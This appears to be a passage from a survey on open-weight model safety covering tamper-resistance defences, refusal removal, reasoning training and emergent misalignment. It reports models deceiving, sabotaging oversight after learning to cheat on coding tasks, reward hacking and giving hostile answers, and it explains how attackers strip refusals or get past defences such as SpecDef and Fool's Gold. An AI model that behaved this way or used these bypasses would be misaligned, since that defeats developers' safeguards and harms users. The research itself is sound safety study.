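#### Base models against tuned ones

A reasonable person might expect a model with safety tuning to resist tampering better than a base model with none. In the Qwen3 family it did, but in Llama 3 the opposite was true. The table gives the average score after malicious tampering, as marked by a small grading model that scores more strictly than the one behind the figures above:

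| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

StrongREJECT's separate scores for refusal and answer quality help explain the difference. After tampering, the tuned Qwen3 4B refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for its base model, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. The tuned and base versions of Llama 3 8B both refused 10%, but the tuned version wrote somewhat better answers. Meta had trained Llama to follow instructions well, and that skill survived tampering better than the refusals did. Alibaba hasn't published the details of Qwen's safety training, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, the company did to make the refusals last a little longer.

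Answer quality also explains why small models seem more resistant to tampering. After malicious tampering, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.76 and the 8B version 0.84 (by the main grader). They refused at nearly the same rate, but the small model gave worse answers. Larger size gave no protection in a shorter trial, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93 after one kind of harmful finetuning, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

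#### What the defences achieved

Of the five hardened models, only TAR noticeably reduced the worst case, by 0.12 from the 0.88 of ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

TAR greatly reduced the model's general ability. Before anyone tampered with it, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. It failed to give the requested letter in 22% of its answers, but more lenient marking that accepted such answers raised its score only to 24%. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, which makes TAR look better than it should. TAR's harm score may be lower partly because the model had become bad at answering anything.

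CRL, a defence that trains a model to separate its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, did not have this drawback. It lowered the average after benign finetuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious finetuning.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from around 40% to below 10% and still left the model easy to tamper with. Four others changed the average after malicious tampering by at most 0.04 on two of the three models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. These runs used each defence's default settings, which may not have suited the models. The researchers also suspect that CTRL's training data caused more of the damage than its method.

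Because several of these defences had assumed a weaker attacker, Hossain and colleagues built a test that allowed only a short finetuning run with nearly all harmless examples, and tuned the defences' settings against it. Some results improved considerably. Booster, which trains a model to gain less from a simulated step of harmful finetuning, lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the researchers returned to the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every case.

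The weaker test resembles cases where a few bad examples slip into an ordinary dataset, or where a customer hides some in data sent to a company's finetuning service. Some defences may well be worth using in those cases, but they provide little protection against someone who has the weights and intends to remove the refusals.

Even TamperBench covers only part of what people can do with downloaded weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the field has focused too much on finetuning, because someone running a model locally can instead manipulate its prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources and doesn't change the weights.

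### Locking the weights against all training

TAR had worked partly by making the attacker's training unstable, though its developers apparently didn't intend this. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to create such instability deliberately and determine how much protection it can give. They first tested whether ten earlier defences, including Rosati's own RepNoise, could keep a model from relearning WMDP's biology questions. All ten failed once the researchers varied the learning rate. At four of the five rates they tried, relearning took 66 to 126 steps with TAR, compared with 10 to 30 for the ordinary model.

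Their own method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), relies on the curvature of the loss. If a loss has the form $\tfrac{1}{2}Lx^2$, where $L$ is the curvature, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta L$. With $L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, $x$ shrinks by a tenth at each step. With $L = 10{,}000$ and the same learning rate, each step multiplies $x$ by −999, and training diverges. An attacker can avoid this by lowering $\eta$ to 0.0001, but the same learning rate applies to the other weights. In a direction where the curvature is still 1, halving $x$ then takes about 6,900 steps instead of seven.

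A developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model does. Imagine a layer that multiplies its input by 3. The developer replaces it with one layer that multiplies by 30,000 and another that divides by 10,000. The output is the same, but if finetuning changes the second factor by just 0.001, the result now changes by 30 times the input. SpecDef does the same to a few of a model's weight matrices:

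$$W = C\,W'$$

$W'$ is the original matrix $W$ with some of its largest singular values multiplied by a large number $\alpha$. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. $C$ is an added layer that cancels the extra stretching.

This takes less than 15 seconds for a version of gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters. It leaves scores on ordinary tests nearly unchanged, which no version of TAR did. When $\alpha$ was large enough, finetuning destroyed the model at every learning rate the researchers tried, and more sophisticated training algorithms didn't help. A smaller $\alpha$ sometimes made harmful finetuning faster than it was with no $\alpha$ at all.

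The lock blocks harmless finetuning as well as harmful, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights. Rosati and colleagues also say that it is not secure against someone who understands it, and they proved that this weakness isn't specific to SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, a developer can slow training without limit only through the weight matrices, and an attacker can undo any such defence by making the model larger. If the largest singular value is $M$, expanding the model to about $k$ times its size reduces that value to $M^{1/k}$. A value of a million thus falls to a thousand in a model twice as large, and to a hundred in one three times as large.

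The defender can multiply $\alpha$ by ten without using more resources, but each such increase adds only a little to the memory and time the attacker needs. In an experiment on a small safety-tuned model, undoing the strongest protection made the model ten times larger. It still needed only 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many home graphics cards have, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

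Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing down training can help against accidents and unskilled attackers but cannot provide security. For security, they suggest looking at methods from outside machine learning, such as encryption or hardware that checks what software it is running. With either method, people would no longer receive weights they can freely run and change.

### Fool's Gold: deceiving whoever removes the refusals

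Other work tries to protect refusals against editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses, informally called abliteration. The results have been similar to those of defenses against finetuning. Russinovich, of Microsoft, mentions a method that plants a false refusal direction for attackers to find and remove. When the attackers adapted, their success rate rose back to 65%.

His own defence, Fool's Gold, is designed on the assumption that the attacker will remove the refusals. Instead of trying to preserve them, it trains the model to give answers afterwards that look right but contain a serious mistake. Banks and armies have long used similar decoys, as has computer security, with fake files and passwords.

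Training again simulates the attack, and in the simulated attacked state the model learns to answer hazardous chemical and biological requests fluently but with one critical element of each answer falsified. Separate losses keep the unmodified model refusing as before and answering harmless questions normally. Russinovich first tested whether a behaviour can stay dormant until an attack by training a model to produce a harmless marker phrase. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before the attack and 99.98% after. When he trained the phrase in the ordinary way, without simulating an attack, it appeared in 78.31% of answers before the attack and 0.14% after.

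He then tested the full defence on eight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, and seven met the criteria he had registered in advance. After an attack removed the refusals from those seven, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw. The same attack on undefended models also produced some wrong answers, but the rate of fatal flaws was 27 to 84 percentage points higher in the defended models.

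Fool's Gold makes the strong assumption that the attacker has no independent source of correct information. On Qwen3-14B, an attacker who compared 64 answers to the same request could piece together a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests. With a perfect way of checking each element, this rose to 41.7%. Comparing answers alone revealed considerably more on some other models. The defence also requires that the developer has never published the original model, since anyone could then use that instead, so it cannot protect any model already on Hugging Face.

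A falsified quantity could make a procedure fail, but it could also make the procedure dangerous in a different way. Russinovich leaves the design of reliably harmless decoys as an open problem. He also doesn't measure the effect on safety researchers, who strip refusals from models to find out what information the models contain and could be misled by the same false answers.

### Whether a higher cost is worth having

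The value of these defences depends on who is modifying the model. Even a weak defence can help against accidental harm, because nobody is trying to get round it. Qi and colleagues count protection against harmless finetuning as progress, provided developers don't claim broader protection. The measured gains are uneven, though. CRL reduced accidental harm by about a quarter in TamperBench, whereas RepNoise failed after finetuning on 100 harmless examples.

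In 2023, one group undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training for less than $200. A defence that made this ten times as expensive would still leave the price below $2,000, which might deter a casual user but not a criminal group. Only one person has to pay, because once somebody uploads a model with the refusals removed, everyone else can download it for free.

Several of these defences would stop people who follow a standard recipe without understanding it, because getting past them takes skill as well as money. The skill barrier is probably falling. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker who has an AI model to do the engineering needs only the money to pay for it. AI agents now routinely carry out software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and adapting a finetuning run to get past a known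 defence is work of that kind.

A defence could still be useful if it delayed attackers for a few months after release without making the model much less useful, because other people would have time to prepare for what the model can do. No defence tested so far comes close to this. Those that leave the model useful add at most hours or days to the attacker's work, and those with a larger effect mostly burden honest users. A developer who released a model with TAR's losses in mathematics, or one that nobody could finetune, would probably lose those users to a competitor's model with ordinary safeguards.

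## Reasoning training and narrow finetuning change more than the task, 2025 to 2026

Most people who finetune a model aren't trying to change its safety, and since early 2025 many of them have wanted better reasoning. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on benchmarks. Researchers soon found that training for reasoning could weaken a model's safety. In February 2025 another team reported that finetuning a model to write insecure code could make it hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

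### Rewards from checkable answers

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of people's judgments. For R1, DeepSeek mostly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as in Tülu 3's last stage, where a program determines the reward by checking the model's answer to a math problem against the known answer or by running its code against tests. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering well.

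The algorithm was group relative policy optimization. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the scores don't differ and the question teaches the model nothing.

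DeepSeek first applied this directly to its base model, with no instruction finetuning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format, not on safety.

The resulting model mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. One stage finetuned the model on about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. It used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

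Few people can run R1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, 2025). It made them by finetuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. The training is the same kind as instruction finetuning, but the answers include long passages of reasoning. The largest model started from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already tuned to refuse harmful requests.

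### R1 and its distilled models against their relatives

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave harmful requests to R1, the distilled 70-billion-parameter model and their closest non-reasoning relatives. The table shows how often each model responded safely, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Model | Policy violations | Cyberattacks | Misuse of a code interpreter | Phishing |
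|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0.0% |

The distilled model did worse than Llama on all four tests. This is a true before-and-after comparison, and the result fits the earlier finding that ordinary finetuning weakens refusals. The distilled model fully answered slightly fewer of *XSTest*'s harmless but alarming prompts than Llama did (94.8% compared with 96.8%), so it didn't become more willing to help across the board.

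The results for R1 and V3 are mixed, and they are harder to interpret because DeepSeek tuned both from the same base model, so neither is an earlier version of the other. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with the company's risk control system, which people who run the weights themselves don't get.

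When a reasoning model complied with a harmful request, its help tended to be more effective. On a scale from 0 to 5, the skill of the phishing attempts rose from 1.61 for Llama to 1.96 for its distilled version, and from 2.17 for V3 to 2.89 for R1. The R1 models' written reasoning was also less safe than their final answers on most tests. Anyone who runs the weights can read that reasoning, so they may get harmful content even if the final answer is a refusal.

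### The safety tax

A developer can try to restore a model's refusals after reasoning training, but this may weaken the model's reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured both effects on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had finetuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, using one version of the data in which each refusal followed the same short piece of reasoning and another in which it followed a long one.

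| Model | Accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then refusals with short reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance that safety training causes, or zero if there is no drop:

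$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{J}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ is the weights before safety training and $\theta$ is the weights after it. The tax was 30.9 percentage points with short reasoning and 7.1 with long reasoning. Safety training with short reasoning left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. A likely cause is that five passes through identical short reasoning taught the model to end its reasoning early. If so, much of the tax came from the format of the examples.

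Safety training can also make a model less accurate without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO, on the long-reasoning refusals, its accuracy on a science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. These rates are only a rough measure of danger, since one of the questions that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word.

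Later work suggests that the trade-off between safety and reasoning is often small when safety training follows reasoning training, though it had seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that training on refusals with LoRA made models about as safe as full finetuning did while keeping their reasoning close to its original level, and that a rank of one was enough. Huang and colleagues had updated every weight, so their refusal training could disrupt reasoning far more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other remedies, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training.

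Reinforcement learning may avoid much of the original damage. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, start from the RLHF objective but replace the reward model with the program's verdict. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under that objective reweights the original model's answers by their reward, which here is the chance of being correct. If correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be safe, this leaves the share of safe answers unchanged. For example, if a model is equally likely to be right and safe, right and unsafe, wrong and safe, or wrong and unsafe, training favours both kinds of right answer equally, so half the answers are safe before and after. The share of safe answers would fall if unsafe shortcuts gave the right answer more often.

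Cho and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 1,418 harmful or controversial prompts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code maintained or improved their safety. The models trained from instruct versions are better evidence than those trained from base models, which had little safety tuning to lose. Similarly, the safety score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell by less than two points in its final stage, which used verifiable rewards. Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning therefore seems more likely to weaken refusals than rewarding correct answers, though nobody has compared the two at the scale of R1.

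### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests comparing DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the updated R1 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

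These figures compare developers, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. In Zhou's tests the safest model by far was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which responded safely to 95% of the phishing requests. The most likely explanation for the gap is that DeepSeek put less effort into safety. Open release doesn't explain it, since gpt-oss also has open weights. A gap of 86 points is also hard to attribute to politics or the choice of jailbreak, although the announcement was openly political, with the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous, and one jailbreak may work better on some models than others. NIST has since evaluated a much stronger successor, DeepSeek V4, but anyone who downloaded the 2025 models can keep using them.

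### Emergent misalignment: insecure code and hostile answers

All these studies asked models for something harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues instead asked harmless questions in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They first announced their finding in February 2025 and published the fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026.

Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions about other subjects. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

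On eight selected questions, 20% of the finetuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. Three sets of control models helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models finetuned on secure code did not show the effect, so learning to program wasn't responsible.
- Models finetuned on the same insecure code did not show it when the user had asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. The code itself was therefore not enough.
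- Models finetuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but didn't become broadly malicious.

Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. An assistant is being helpful when it gives a teacher flawed code on request, but not when it slips the same flaw into a stranger's program.

The rate reached about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, but no more than about 8% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The base version of that Qwen model had a higher rate, so the effect doesn't depend on safety tuning. That comparison is rough because the base model answered every question with code after finetuning, so the team had to present the questions as programming tasks. Some answers were hard to classify, such as a script that displays "join my cult".

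Misaligned answers also became more common when GPT-4o had to answer in a format closer to its training data, such as Python code. A developer who tests a finetuned model only with ordinary chat questions may therefore underestimate the problem.

### Lost refusals, weaker safety and a changed character

Betley's controls show why "less safe" can mean different things. A model that has lost its refusals answers harmful requests but otherwise behaves as before, like the models finetuned to comply. A more general loss of safety also affects how a model handles risk when it runs code, acts as an agent or reasons in writing, as with the distilled Llama model. A model whose character has changed makes harmful suggestions to people whose requests were harmless, but may still refuse an explicit request for help with a crime, as Betley's insecure-code models typically did.

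Other experiments also suggest that a model's character can change while its refusals barely do. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested a misaligned Qwen model with StrongREJECT's forbidden requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, finetuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. Each model's average refusal rate moved by less than seven percentage points, even in models whose other behaviour changed greatly. Someone who checks a derivative only for harmful compliance could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous advice in response to harmless questions.

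### Small models and very small adapters

Because GPT-4o is a large closed model, researchers wanted an example of emergent misalignment that they could examine in detail. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced several by finetuning open Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

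They also produced the effect with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 trainable parameters. So few parameters seem unlikely to encode a new set of values, which suggests that finetuning activates something the model already contains.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find what finetuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after finetuning on bad advice and chose the 1,000, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had increased most. Then they strengthened or weakened these features to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

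The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the finetuned models behave better. Several other important features corresponded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. When finetuning rewards bad advice about cars, the model can lower the loss by learning false facts about cars, or by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice in general, which it already learned to imitate in pretraining. In the second case, it also takes on the character's other behaviour. In a related experiment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, and its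 written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

Cho's reassuring findings about reinforcement learning on checkable answers may apply only while the check works. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved normally. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The evidence that these features control the behaviour is strong, because researchers can increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting them.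 There is weaker evidence about why models learn the character from finetuning rather than the narrow lesson. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations based on the context that the data implies and on the training process.

### How far a little good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model finetuned on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after a longer run. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour.

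Rao and colleagues have since cast doubt on how quickly such repairs work. They finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice didn't make the rank-1 version misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. This doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which concerned a different model and different data, but any replication of that result should check whether the safe and risky answers differ in length.

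Preventing the problem may be easier than repairing it. OpenAI found that the effect appeared with 25% bad examples in the health data or 75% in the code data. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, before any test of the model's answers detected a problem, so it could serve as an early warning. Developers of open-weight models can monitor such features, though so far only specialists do.

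### Replications and failures in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two runs, while three others did in one. The original 20% rate was also partly due to the choice of questions, because Betley's team had picked those eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

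Differences in training data explain much of the apparent inconsistency between this result and Turner's results on small models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after finetuning on bad medical advice and never after finetuning on insecure code. Bad advice seems to trigger misalignment much more strongly than insecure code in open models. This is worrying for ordinary developers because a dataset of customer questions is more likely to contain bad advice than thousands of hidden security flaws.

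Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can usually avoid the effect by stopping training sooner. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before its other answers got worse. Betley and colleagues had looked for such a gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and concluded that stopping early would not be a reliable fix. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that early stopping removed the effect in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models but only suppressed it in another. It also cites a study in which three common remedies all reduced misalignment, but particular contexts, including entirely harmless prompts, could still trigger it.

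A single rate can miss a good deal as well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is uneven across questions, and that a model's activations before finetuning partly predict which answers will go bad. Domingues and colleagues therefore replaced the usual eight questions with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded items on the same subject as the finetuning data and trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, which showed almost no effect. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before finetuning and $r'$ after, its score is

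$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. Insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, on average across the eight models, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

| Model | Average over eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
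| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Size made no clear difference here, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible. But the models they found consistently susceptible all had more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the table has 70 billion. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also dropped nearly seven points on ordinary capability tests. Each score is an average over the 13 finetuning datasets, with only one training run per model and dataset.

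The two newest models changed least, which might mean that developers have learned to make a model's character more stable. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA adapters didn't modify an important part of 48 of its 64 layers, so full finetuning might affect it more. Gemma-4-31B changed little on average but a lot in one behaviour, deception. Its deception score was 0.425, so if it had deceived in 60% of the test cases before finetuning, it would have deceived in 77% afterwards.

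## Leaving knowledge out and testing the worst case before release, 2025 to 2026

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the harm it can do depends on the knowledge and abilities that remain. A model that never learned how a dangerous virus spreads can't explain it, even with its refusals removed. Developers can filter dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data, or they can remove the refusals before release and test what the model can do without them.

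Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much the refusals of existing models conceal. They gave each model a score:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of WMDP's multiple-choice questions that the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the score without refusals minus the score with them.

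In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from typically below 5% to as high as 95%. At those compliance rates, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the score overstates what small models know, and the real difference between small and large models is probably greater.

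With their refusals in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen no sign that the larger ones were more dangerous. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The score is only a proxy, because WMDP's questions are harmless in themselves and a model may do worse on dangerous ones.

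### Deep Ignorance: filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can keep knowledge of biological threats out of a model from the start. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. They removed text about biological threats from a large dataset and trained new models on the rest.

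Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms from a list, which the team had Llama 3.3 70B compile from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects of concern. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain threat-related knowledge, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold. The team had trained ModernBERT on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish such text from ordinary biology.

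Word searches require so little computation that the whole process took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. The second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. One model's data was unfiltered. The "strong" filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the web text and 9.36% of the specialised documents. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way but used ModernBERT to restore many of the flagged specialised documents, so it removed only 4.96% of the specialised documents.

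The team first had to fix WMDP before testing the models. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on its biology questions, so a model could do well with little knowledge of the subject. The team kept 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one.

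The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models protected by circuit breaking. That method is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects.

Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology. That is much better than TAR, which badly damaged performance in mathematics and coding. The models were weak to begin with, though. The team stopped training once the models passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and didn't tune them to chat. The strong filter also removed about one document in twelve, many of them harmless, and standard benchmarks may not measure everything a model loses as a result.

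The filtered models' greatest advantage was their resistance to learning the missing material. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining withstood.

### Why missing knowledge differs from suppressed knowledge

Unlearning methods such as circuit breaking and TAR suppress facts that remain in the weights, so later finetuning only has to undo the suppression. If the facts were filtered out of the pretraining data, finetuning has to teach them to the model, much as pretraining would have.

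O'Brien and colleagues tested their models by finetuning them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge, as the TAR model had in a similar test, while the filtered ones did not improve.

Filtering the training data protects well against accidents, because harmless finetuning can weaken a model's refusals but can't supply the knowledge of biological weapons that was filtered out.

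O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had another model rewrite the scientific documents with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in the other, and added the rewritten documents to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

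### The price of relearning

Ten thousand steps is a record for this kind of defence, but it is still a small amount of finetuning. The 305 million tokens equal about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such finetuning run would cost about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report only that their models resisted finetuning for that long. If restoring the knowledge took ten times as much finetuning, it would still cost only around $500.

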